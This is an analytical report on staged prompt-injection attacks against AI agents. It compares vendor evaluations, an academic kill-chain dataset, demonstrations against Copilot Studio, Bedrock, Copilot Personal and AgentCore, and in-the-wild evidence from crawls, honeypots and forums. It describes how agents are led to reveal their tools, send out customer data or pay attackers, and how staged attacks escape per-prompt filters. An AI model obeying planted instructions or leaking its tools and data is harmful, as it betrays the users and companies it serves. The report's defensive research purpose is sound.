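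OpenAI tests resistance to prompt injection with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses in training. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, presumably for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. These are averages per query, so they don't show how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.21% chance of success on each would succeed at least once in 200 attempts about a third of the time. Training against GPT-Red may also make the model better at resisting GPT-Red than at resisting other attackers.

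TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's previous generation of models also had low failure rates against direct injection and higher ones against indirect attacks, which arrived through tools and outside content. A developer whose long-conversation tests include only a hostile user therefore omits the indirect attacks to which its agents have been more vulnerable.

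Anthropic publishes both single-turn and multi-turn results for another kind of misuse, requests that could interfere with elections. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, gave harmless answers to 99.67% of 300 harmful single-turn requests. In multi-turn conversations, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. The four other Claude models tested scored 100% on single requests and between 88% and 93% on conversations. The conversations were separate test cases with their own scoring, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, the single-turn results alone would suggest that the models handle these requests almost perfectly.

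OpenAI also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It runs these tests with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. Detecting a staged attack would require something similar, although in these tests the model has to recognise a person's intentions rather than a planted instruction.

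### Coverage of the main tests

The table lists the official and commercial tests. "When the attacker can react" distinguishes attackers who improve their text before the test from those who respond during it.

| Evaluation | Attacker | When the attacker can react | Tries | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking tests, 2025 (CAISI) | People writing for the tested model | While writing the attack | One; 25 in a separate test | 81%; 57% rising to 80% in the separate test |
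| Public competition (CAISI) | More than 400 people | Between attempts | Over 250,000 in total | At least one against each of 13 models |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Fixed attacks from competitions | Never | Up to 15 per case | 0.1% after one, 1.0% after 15 |
| Coding, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Newer version of Shade | In training, against older models | 200 per case | 56.87%; 12.80% with probes |
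| Computer use, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Shade | While being optimised on the test cases | 200 per case | 0.07% |
| Browser use, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Fixed attacks that worked on an older model | Never | 10 per case | 2.64%; none with auto mode |
| Indirect injection, Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-Red | Not stated | Average per query | 0.21% |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks, Astra (OpenAI) | Automated attackers kept out of training | After each reply | Several budgets | Fewer than against earlier models |

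Anthropic says its Shade tests cover attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with the model. Shade was trained this way, but it is less clear whether it also learns from its failures during the 200 attempts on a new model, which would make the test more like a real adaptive attack.

None of the injection results in the table covers text that enters an agent's memory in one session and does harm in another, or a planted instruction that passes from one agent to the next. Repeating a short test cannot cover these cases. Elsewhere in its card, Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its automated alignment audit, which searches for harmful behaviour by the model itself. It says the audit has relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios and very long tasks.

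### What the attacker already knows

Anthropic calls the assumptions behind its Shade tests deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know the target's deployment and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

A real attacker would use reconnaissance to try to close the first of these gaps. The Shade tests can't measure what reconnaissance adds, and neither can the academic benchmarks that give the attacker such knowledge from the start.

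The gap may be smaller than Anthropic's argument implies, since attacks that CAISI tested in one environment also worked in three others. But that experiment used an older model, and all four environments belong to the same benchmark. Shade's results are only weak evidence for a larger gap, because nobody has published its success rate on coding scenarios it had not trained on. Adding unfamiliar scenarios would be simple and would show how much of the 56.87% depends on knowing the target.

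### When finding something out counts as success

None of the results above measure information gathering as a separate outcome. Gray Swan's benchmark counts the theft of private data, but as the final harm. An agent that only revealed its tool list or described its user's work would not have caused any of the harms the benchmark lists.

Two of CAISI's malicious goals contain a reconnaissance step. In one, the agent must find out whom the user is meeting that day and send each person a deceptive email addressed to them by name. In the other, it must identify the five largest files in the user's cloud storage before stealing and deleting them. CAISI measures whether the agent carries out the malicious task, so an agent that looked up the meetings but sent no emails would presumably count as having resisted, even though it had completed the first stage of the attack chain.

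Without changing the attack, a test could record both whether the agent completes the search and whether it takes the harmful action. CAISI argues for reporting each goal separately because an average hides which goals are easy and which are dangerous. The same reasoning applies to stages, since a single pass or fail hides how far an agent went. If many agents complete the search and stop before the harmful action, the defence depends heavily on that last refusal, whereas refusing the search keeps the information from the attacker.

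Anthropic already uses graded scoring to test for a different danger, a model running an influence campaign. It tells a version of its model without the usual safety training to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. In one of the two scenarios, the model's tasks include identifying divisions among voters and writing messages to suit them, so what it finds out shapes what it does next. The model faces account bans and other obstacles, and can earn up to 32 points for its performance. The model is the attacker in this test rather than a hijacked agent, but tests of attacks on agents could also award points for partial progress.

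### Cost and repeatability

Staged tests would be harder to run than existing ones because the attacker needs more turns, the environment must track every change, and two runs may diverge after the first reply. A developer could reasonably prefer a fixed test that gives nearly the same result each time.

Evaluators say the main difficulty is keeping up with new attacks. CAISI cites the enormous number of possible attacks in ordinary language and the difficulty of working out which ones transfer between models. It supports competitions because known attacks become less informative as models learn to resist them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

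Fixed tests are also less repeatable than they look. Gray Swan discovered that models had been able to think in runs that earlier Anthropic system cards labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed. Models that contestants attacked directly also do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not in the contest, so Anthropic now leaves the attacked models out of its comparison. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards because its test data, policies and graders change.

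Testing longer attacks would take more work per attempt, but developers and institutes already put considerable work into testing. Anthropic runs 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 attempts for one model in one configuration, and does this both with and without probes. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, then published their improvements so that others could use them. Some of the resources now used for repeated attempts could go to fewer but longer attacks.

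Using the same fixed attacker on every model would make longer tests easier to compare. Gray Swan already trains an automated attacker once and runs it unchanged on several models. The same could work for an attacker that reads each reply before choosing its next step. Individual runs would differ, but enough of them would give a stable attack success rate. Replaying recorded conversations, as Uchibeke did, takes fewer resources, but later stages no longer depend on earlier ones. A fixed attacker would still become outdated, as Shade did, so evaluators would have to replace it regularly and run the old and new versions side by side for a time.

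## Demonstrations against deployed products

Security researchers often attack deployed AI products and publish the results. Some of these attacks have multiple stages, which developers' tests leave out. The largest collection comes from Brodt and colleagues, who applied their promptware kill chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, most of them demonstrations by researchers.

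### Thirty-six attacks, stage by stage

Brodt and colleagues recorded which of their seven stages each attack went through. Adding up their entries gives these counts:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the collection | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Initial access | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Privilege escalation (jailbreaking) | 2 | 11 | 20 | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
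| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Command and control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Four or more stages | 0 | 7 | 15 | 22 |

Thirteen attacks in the collection reached four stages and nine reached five, the most that any attack reached. The average rose from 2.7 stages in 2023 to 3.75 in 2024 and 3.95 after that, and Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have covered steadily more of the chain over time. But most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on only three attacks. The share of attacks that reached five stages barely changed, from 25% in 2024 to 29% afterward.

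The totals also depend on a broad definition of persistence. Nine of the 17 attacks with this stage qualify because the planted text stayed in an email, a document or a similar item that the application might retrieve again. An attacker who sends an email meets this definition with almost no extra effort. If those nine attacks were not credited with persistence, the number of attacks reaching four stages would fall from 22 to 17.

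The paper gives three different figures for attacks with four or more stages. The abstract has "at least twenty-one", the introduction has "at least fifteen", and the table of stage counts adds up to 22. Fifteen is the number for 2025 and January 2026 alone. The 21 may come from an error in the 2024 count, since the text lists two five-stage attacks for that year and the table lists three. The text also gives both five and six as the number of 2024 attacks with persistence, but the individual entries show five. These differences are small, and the lower figures are still correct because they are stated as "at least".

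### The single reconnaissance entry

Brodt and colleagues record reconnaissance in only one attack in the collection, a research demonstration from August 2024. One of them, Ben Nassi, also co-wrote the 2024 study. The attacker typed the prompt directly into an application, and the prompt made the model examine its surroundings, identify what was there and choose what to do next. The attack could make the application unavailable and change a table in its database. Brodt and colleagues describe the target only as a "GenAI-powered app", so by their coding the collection contains no case of reconnaissance against a named commercial product.

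Akamai, a cloud and security company, describes reconnaissance as a normal part of attacks on agents. It reports that successful prompt attacks rarely rely on generic phrases, and that attackers systematically probe the system to learn its tools, its rules and the structure of its data.

The two accounts are compatible because Brodt and colleagues count as reconnaissance only the information that a prompt gathers after reaching the model. A researcher may read the documentation, open a trial account and discard a dozen drafts before writing the prompt that works, but none of this counts. For example, their collection includes Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and, in November 2024, gave away $47,000 on the 482nd attempt. They code the attack as having three stages and leave out whatever people learned from the first 481 attempts.

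The low count is therefore weak evidence of how much attackers learn beforehand, though it does suggest that few published attacks rely on the victim's model to do that learning. Finding cases where early discoveries mattered requires reading the discoverers' own reports.

### A customer service agent that listed its tools

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents without programming. In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with it. Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents, built a simplified replica of the agent, attacked it and reported the results to Microsoft in February 2025.

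The agent read every message sent to a customer service mailbox that anyone could write to. It forwarded each one to the right employee with some background on the customer, using a file that listed who handled each account, a tool that fetched customer records from Salesforce, and a tool for sending email.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a separate discovery phase. One email led the agent to send the attacker the names of its knowledge sources, and another led it to send a list of its tools, including an internal tool that Copilot Studio agents use to search their files.

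In Zenity Labs' second *AgentFlayer* post, the attacker used the name of the account file to obtain its entire contents, about ten rows in the replica. The attacker also knew which tool fetched customer records, and had dozens of them sent out in one email. No employee had to click on or approve anything.

This attack resembles the invented mail assistant example in the first section, since the agent's answers supplied both the target and the means of reaching it. It is unclear how much the discovery helped, for two reasons. Zenity's researchers had built the agent, so they already knew the file's name and which tools they had connected. A real attacker would have to trust the agent's answers, and a language model can make up such details. Zenity also doesn't report trying to steal the data without the discovery phase, so there is no baseline for judging how much the names added.

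Each new email triggered the agent again, so the phases probably took place in separate sessions. An analyst who looked at only one session would have seen the agent reveal its tools or send out records, but not the connection between the two.

The number of stages counted in this case also varies widely between sources. The ATLAS record in PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio* divides the attack into 14 steps and classifies it as an exercise, while Zenity's two posts divide it into two phases. Brodt and colleagues did not include it among the 36 attacks they coded. Their entry called AgentFlayer is a different Zenity attack, on the programming tool Cursor.

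Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2025 and issued a fix on 24 April, two months after Zenity's report. It rated the problem critical and paid Zenity $8,000. The original attack emails no longer worked after the fix. Zenity's tests suggest that Microsoft mainly added a classifier that detects injected instructions, and Zenity expects differently worded attacks can still succeed.

Later work lends some support to this. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Tenable manipulated a Copilot Studio agent into changing the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0 (Tenable, *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, 2025). This shows that agents built on the platform remained open to manipulation, but not that the April fix failed to do what it was designed to do, since both the attack and the agent were different.

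Zenity also recommends the simpler measure of specifying exactly which addresses can trigger an agent. Where this is practical, it stops an outsider before the discovery phase begins. It would suit some agents better than others, since a customer service mailbox, for example, has to accept messages from strangers.

### Mapping a team of agents

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, published by Unit 42 in April 2026, describes a four-stage attack method in which two of the stages are discovery. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined applications built with Amazon's Bedrock service in which a supervisor agent divides a user's request among specialist agents. These applications have two operating modes. In one, the supervisor handles every request. In the other, a router sends simple requests directly to a specialist and only complicated ones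 to the supervisor.

Unit 42 attacked a sample application that Amazon provides for training. The application had three specialist agents for forecasting energy use, advising on solar panels and managing peak demand. The attacker was an ordinary user of the application's chat window.

The attacker first learned the operating mode, which determines how a message reaches a specialist, and then learned what each specialist did. The supervisor had instructions not to disclose its tools or the other agents. It withheld exact names but described the specialists' work clearly enough for the attacker to direct messages to a particular one. In the third stage, the attacker used these descriptions to send instructions to a chosen specialist, which carried them out in the fourth.

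Unit 42 demonstrated three outcomes:

- The solar agent paraphrased its own instructions.
- The peak-demand agent described its tools, including the inputs they required.
- The solar agent opened a false support ticket that awarded the attacker a refund and credits.

The first two attacks are reconnaissance, so the attacker was still gathering information in the stage that Unit 42 calls exploitation. Unit 42 presents the three attacks as a progression in which leaked information leads to misuse of a tool. Its examples don't quite establish that, because the detailed tool descriptions came from the peak-demand agent and the false ticket came from the solar agent. However, the ticket did depend on the earlier discovery that the application had a solar specialist.

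Before sending any message, the researchers had also done more traditional reconnaissance by analysing Bedrock's default prompt templates. The templates showed how the two modes differ and what the supervisor is instructed not to disclose. The sample application used these templates unchanged. An application with custom ones would presumably have been harder to map.

The supervisor's instruction to keep quiet was only partly effective as a defence against reconnaissance. The researchers left Amazon's filter for prompt attacks off during the experiment. When they later turned it on, it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. They found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and Amazon's security team confirmed that the filter and an earlier screening step block these attacks if developers configure them properly.

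A filter for prompt attacks can therefore stop a staged attack if it recognises a message that the chain needs. Unit 42 doesn't report how the filter performed against attackers who revised their messages after being blocked. The harm was limited to a test system, where the researchers owned the accounts and nobody paid the refund.

### Copilot and the attacker's server

*Reprompt*, which the data security company Varonis made public in January 2026, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The attack gathered information about the user, whereas the attacker in the Bedrock case sought information about the agents. The victim clicked once on a link to Microsoft's own site, which opened Copilot with the attacker's text already entered. Copilot then exchanged messages with the attacker's server, and kept doing so even if the victim closed the chat.

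The attacker's server could collect the user's name and location, other facts Copilot had about them, and a summary of their last conversation. According to Varonis, it could also base each new request on earlier answers. If an answer revealed the user's industry, for instance, the server could then request more sensitive information.

The sequence that Varonis published works through a preset list of items, requesting the next one whatever the last answer was. Varonis said the channel would also let an attacker choose requests based on earlier answers, but the published sequence doesn't demonstrate this.

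Reconnaissance is hard to separate from theft when the information is about a person. The victim's location is private, so obtaining it is already a harm, but it may also help the attacker decide what to ask next. Brodt and colleagues record five stages for this attack, including command and control, and leave the reconnaissance column empty. This follows from their definition, because the next request comes from the attacker's server rather than from the original prompt. An analyst with a broader definition could reasonably have filled in the column, which would raise its total from one attack to two.

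The opening prompt contains none of the later requests, so Varonis concludes that nobody can tell from it alone which data the attacker will take. A test or filter limited to the first input might still catch the attack by recognising that input as suspicious, but it couldn't measure the damage. Varonis advises vendors to treat text that arrives through a link as untrusted and to keep safeguards active during repeated actions and follow-up requests.

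Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that Varonis reported the attack to Microsoft on 31 August 2025 and that Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026. Microsoft confirmed the patch to Varonis. The attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. In June 2026, however, Varonis announced SearchLeak, a similar chain in Copilot's enterprise search function that started from the same kind of link. Varonis considers SearchLeak more dangerous for organisations because the assistant can read whatever the employee can.

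### From one cloud agent to all the others

Zenity's *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), published on 8 October 2026, describes another staged attack, on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents in Amazon's cloud, AWS. An attacker who could chat with just one publicly accessible agent could obtain its AWS credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including their source code, private conversations, memories and stored keys for other services.

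The first stage produced credentials that the rest of the attack required. Credentials mainly give an attacker access rather than describe the target, so in Brodt and colleagues' terms this is mainly lateral movement. It could still serve as reconnaissance for a further attack, since source code and stored conversations would show an attacker how a company's other agents work and who uses them. Cornelißen points out that only the first step is new. Cloud security teams have known for years that credentials with overly broad permissions let an intruder move from one system to the next.

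The first step has been harder since February 2026. According to Zenity, AWS also narrowed the default permissions sometime between June and the end of September. AWS doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability.

A second demonstration from 2026 is closer to live reconnaissance. Researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs built an attack called ChatMate for the Black Hat USA security conference, targeting what they describe as a mainstream enterprise AI assistant. A single malicious document lets the attacker read what the assistant reads and send it new prompts in real time. The attacker can then look at each result before choosing the next request, which Reprompt's preset list doesn't allow.

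### Flaw, setting or intended behaviour

Vendors disagree about what counts as a flaw. Microsoft treated both Copilot attacks as flaws in its products and patched them. AWS changed the permissions in the AgentCore case but denied that there had been a vulnerability. Zenity (2025) reports that responses also differed across the wider set of AgentFlayer attacks, which also targeted ChatGPT, Salesforce's Einstein and Cursor. OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches, while other vendors declined to because they considered the behaviour intended.

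Both positions have some merit. Agents are supposed to act on what they read, and customers decide which tools to connect and who may send messages. Zenity itself calls the customer service agent it demonstrated "misconfigured", because anonymous users could trigger an agent that had privileged access. But Zenity had modelled it on an agent that Microsoft presented as an example to follow.

It is even less obvious that an agent describing itself is a flaw, since a customer may well want an assistant to explain what it can do. In the published accounts that give details of the fixes, the vendor filtered incoming text or reduced permissions. None describes a change meant to stop an agent from revealing its tools, so a company that wants to prevent this kind of reconnaissance probably has to do so itself.

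### Why demonstrations don't give a frequency

A successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible against one version of one product, in one configuration. But Zenity, Unit 42 and Varonis don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate for even one product. The email attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI described is unusual because it has a reported success rate.

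Published attacks are also a biased sample, because teams that fail may not publish. If a hundred teams attack a product and only the five that succeed publish, readers will see five attempts, all successful. The collection grew from three attacks in 2023 to 21 in its last period, which could reflect weaker products, more agents to attack, or more researchers looking for weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four new demonstrations in roughly ten days in July 2026, but that count also depends on how many teams were trying.

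Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they publish. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because so many are exaggerated, but still finds Zenity's account sobering. Microsoft's response is stronger evidence that the attack worked, because a vendor otherwise has little reason to confirm a problem, rate it as critical and pay for the report.

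SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that Rein Security found a chain of weaknesses in a major retailer's assistant that could let attackers bypass its security controls. The retailer is unnamed, so outsiders have no vendor statement to compare with Rein Security's account.

Estimates of how many companies are exposed come closer to measuring how often attacks happen, but they count vulnerable companies rather than attacks. In August 2026 the security company Tenet reported that half of the Fortune 500 were vulnerable to a technique that deceives agents with fake reports (Coker, 2026, *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*). Even if the estimate is right, a company can stay vulnerable for years without anyone attacking it.

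## Attacks observed in use

Evidence of what attackers have tried comes from searches of the web, security companies' filters, criminal forums and honeypots (decoy servers with no legitimate users). It includes thousands of planted instructions and a lot of probing, but as of 5 December 2026, these sources contain no confirmed case of a malicious attacker who first learned about a particular agent and then used that knowledge against it.

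### Planted text on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers reviewed the matches to separate real instructions from tutorials and articles about the subject, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two indexes of internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387.

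The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or corrupting its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 |

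Site operators had placed about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, and most were aimed at crawlers and data scrapers. Much of this activity is part of a dispute over who may collect a website's content. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine were requests for the model's system prompt, which could serve as reconnaissance. A web archive can't show whether any agent answered or what the injection's author did with the answer.

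The totals also overstate how many people were involved. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. Some of this repetition probably comes from searching for stock phrases, which favors text built from templates.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models asked to summarise the pages. Small models followed the injections in 8% of runs when they received the pages as plain text. Closed-source models followed them in 0.6% of runs across all page formats. An agent with tools might behave differently.

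In April 2026, Google reported a similar search of Common Crawl. Its staff matched known phrases, used the Gemini model to classify the author's intent and checked the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI systems away, along with a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts behind this figure, so it could reflect a small number of pages, such as a rise from 25 to 33.

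Other companies have published individual cases. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (dated 3 March 2026 by VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*) includes a scam page with hidden text meant to get the page past an AI ad reviewer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that in April the security company Forcepoint found ten injections on live sites, with aims including fraud, data destruction and theft of access keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although shared templates suggested some organised tooling.

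### Pages that ask agents to pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the cloud security company Zscaler (July 2026), contains the clearest published example of criminals targeting agents' money. It describes two campaigns. In one, a fake documentation page told programming agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The attacker had filled the page with search terms so that agents searching for help would find it, and had ten code repositories linked to similar sites. In the other, a site posing as the cryptocurrency service DeBank contained hidden text telling models to treat it as the official DeBank site.

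Zscaler tested both on its own agent, running on 26 models. Four models made the payment in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine under some conditions, but none did when they also had the official site to compare.

Zscaler's tests show only that the pages could deceive some agents, although the company claims "measurable real-world impact". SC Media confirms that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, all larger than the amount the page requested. The page also accepted cards and was also meant to deceive human developers, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone paid by card or whether an agent was involved.

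Zscaler did not establish that the campaigns stole any money, but OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that they caused financial losses. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated and doesn't treat it as its official view. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database could record an unconfirmed theft.

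The attacker made assumptions about agents in general, which an attacker can do without studying any particular one. The page suits an agent that is looking for a software library and can pay for things. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen the low price to stay within agents' usual spending limits.

### Rising detections and tools for sale

A widely repeated claim that prompt injection detections rose fivefold between March and May 2026 comes from Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). The increase was only in long prompts, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly stable. Check Point Research says in its summary that detections in long prompts approached 1% of observed prompts in May. The chart in the full report plots separate rates for short and long prompts, so the 1% may well be a share of long prompts alone. The chart doesn't show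 the number of prompts or the length at which a prompt counts as long.

Check Point Research says the rise is consistent with more indirect injection, because long prompts often contain web pages, documents and tool output. It adds that agents' prompts have grown as companies use agents for more work. More outside text would therefore pass through Check Point's filters, including the pranks and anti-scraping notices that Google found. False alarms may also have increased, since most of Google's initial matches were harmless material about prompt injection. The figure is evidence that filters flag more long prompts, but it doesn't show how many came from criminals or how many attacks worked.

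In July 2026, the email security company Proofpoint published *Notes from Underground*, based on its monitoring of closed criminal forums. It found criminals building prompt injection tools and offering them from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Articles such as Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) covered the research in August.

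Proofpoint doesn't say how many sellers or customers it found. It calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. It hasn't seen hidden-text injection used regularly or on a large scale, and suspects that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. None of the tools it describes has a function for learning about the target agent before an attack.

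### Probing of servers and chatbots

Honeypots (decoy systems) provide the best counts of reconnaissance. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a honeypot that imitates Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. They ran four copies, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. The honeypots recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

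About 79% of the interactions were requests for information such as the software version or the list of available models. Another 19% were calls to the models themselves, mostly with trivial questions such as sums, probably to check that a model was there and identify it. In more than 4,000 prompts, visitors asked directly about the model or its setup, including its system prompt and access permissions. Some offered the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently to see whether it would work as an agent.

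In a smaller part of the traffic, visitors went beyond probing and tried to reach stored credentials, run cryptocurrency-mining software or replace models with altered ones. One campaign combined several kinds of attack, but some of the vulnerability numbers it used don't exist or have nothing to do with the software. This looks more like a script working through a list than an attacker responding to what they had learned about the server.

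Elzer and colleagues caution that legitimate research scanners also produce such traffic. Their decoys imitated a model server with no users or private documents, so visitors could find little of the kind of information that mattered in the mail assistant example. Many visitors may have just wanted free use of a model.

Other records of probing are broader but less detailed. Elzer and colleagues report that HIVE-AI, a honeypot that imitated five AI services, received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded more than 91,000 sessions against AI systems. Val writes in *Lakera Bulletin* that the sessions took place between October 2025 and January 2026 and included systematic probing of language-model endpoints.

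*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes decoys that imitate MCP servers and the agent gateway OpenClaw, as well as ordinary model servers. In their first deployment, the decoys caught a program for stealing cloud credentials, which arrived from three sources through a gateway's feature for testing MCP connections. The program targeted the software around an agent and didn't need to deceive a model.

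Lakera, which sells filters for AI applications, reviewed 30 days of chatbot activity in the last quarter of 2025 and found that attackers most often tried to extract the system prompt. A "meaningful share" of the other attempts seemed designed to learn when the model refuses, which Lakera regards as reconnaissance.

Lakera's data come from both customers' applications and a game in which players try to trick agents. Lakera's article doesn't separate the two sources or give counts, and a player who extracts a system prompt may only want to win the game. Check Point Research repeats the finding about system prompts but cites the same article, so its report doesn't add a second measurement.

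### Attacks on agents and attacks with agents

Reports on AI and crime often group attacks on a victim's agent with attacks in which the attacker uses an agent to break into something else, which may contain no AI. The main claim in Check Point Research's 2026 report, that AI now runs live intrusions, concerns the second kind. When attackers use Gemini for reconnaissance, as Google's threat analysts have documented, they are usually studying people and networks.

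Some programming agents automatically read and trust a project's configuration files, which attackers can use to control either their own agents or a victim's. Check Point Research describes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attacker put hacking instructions into such a file once, and the attacker's own agent followed them in every later session. If an attacker planted such a file in a victim's project, the victim's agent would follow the attacker's instructions and act against its owner.

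Defenders use prompt injection too. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reviews honeypots whose planted text makes attacking agents reveal or sabotage themselves. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections on 18 hosts that acted as traps for AI visitors. Injection counts therefore include some that protect websites from agents, and there may be few attacks on agents among the incidents counted as "AI attacks".

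Confirmed malicious attacks have targeted agents' tools and configuration. According to Check Point Research, a worm called GlassWorm copied itself into MCP packages in more than 150 code repositories. Another worm planted itself in Claude Code and other programming tools as it moved between machines. These attacks have several stages, but Check Point Research doesn't report that either worm examined an agent before selecting its next action. Such reconnaissance may have been unnecessary because many installations of a popular tool load the same kinds of files.

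### Has anyone seen the full pattern?

A confirmed case would need evidence that an attacker obtained information about a particular agent, that the information shaped a later step, and that the attacker was malicious. The published records contain parts of this evidence. Lakera observed people trying to extract instructions but doesn't report what they did afterwards. Elzer and colleagues recorded both probing and attempted exploitation but didn't show that the probing guided the exploitation attempts. Zscaler found malicious pages written for agents in general.

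Freysa, an AI agent that gave away $47,000 in 2024 after hundreds of failed attempts to make it do so, is perhaps the closest case to a real attack informed by reconnaissance. Participants could learn from earlier failures, and the money was real. But Freysa was a public game that invited these attempts, so it is weak evidence of how criminals behave.

These sources don't include companies' private incident files or Microsoft's records of attacks on its own products. A complete chain may therefore have occurred without appearing in these sources.

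### Why staged attacks could go unseen

A filter that scores prompts one at a time produces figures like Check Point Research's, in which the first and last stages of an attack appear as unrelated entries, if they appear at all. Hammouchi and Lenzini similarly argue that a single request to a honeypot reveals little about an automated agent, while a session of tool calls can show what the agent is trying to do. They therefore designed their decoys to track sessions.

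Even a complete log may not show which stages belong to the same attack. Elzer and colleagues treat requests as one session if they come from the same address and software with no gap longer than 30 minutes. An attacker who probes from one address and returns from another the next day would appear as two visitors. Fewer than half of the addresses requested the server's front page. The researchers think this may be because attackers choose targets from public search engines such as Shodan or divide the stages between addresses. Reconnaissance through a search engine leaves no trace on the target.

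Probing looks like normal use because customers also ask chatbots what they can do, and developers also send simple sums to check that a model works. Lakera classes some requests with no obvious harmful intent as exploratory probes, but this is hard to judge without knowing what came next.

Web searches miss attacks placed in private mailboxes, calendars and company documents, because Common Crawl contains none of these. It also contains little social media. Khodayari and colleagues add that a malicious site could show its hidden text only to certain agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else. An ordinary crawler would never see the hidden text. The site would have to identify each visitor before attacking, which is a simple form of reconnaissance. Searches for known phrases would also tend to miss text that reads like routine office business, the style OpenAI associates with the most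 effective attacks.

More skilled attackers are probably harder to observe. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) found that capable developers of AI-built malware leave far fewer traces in open forums than beginners do. The same may be true of people who attack agents. Some attackers can also recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when told what to look for, and 19% of the time otherwise.

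The victim is best placed to connect the stages of an attack, but none of these studies uses a victim's logs. A company may not have kept any, and it has little incentive to publish logs that contain customers' messages and show how its agent failed.

### Where demonstrations and observations disagree

Researchers have shown that planted text can make commercial assistants hand over customer records and private conversations. On the open web, fewer than one in a thousand of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were attempts at theft. Google found no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Either criminals have been slow to adopt these methods, or they use them in email and company documents, which web searches don't cover. Proofpoint described tools for generating malicious emails and invitations, which makes the second explanation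 possible, but it did not see them in regular use, which favours the first.

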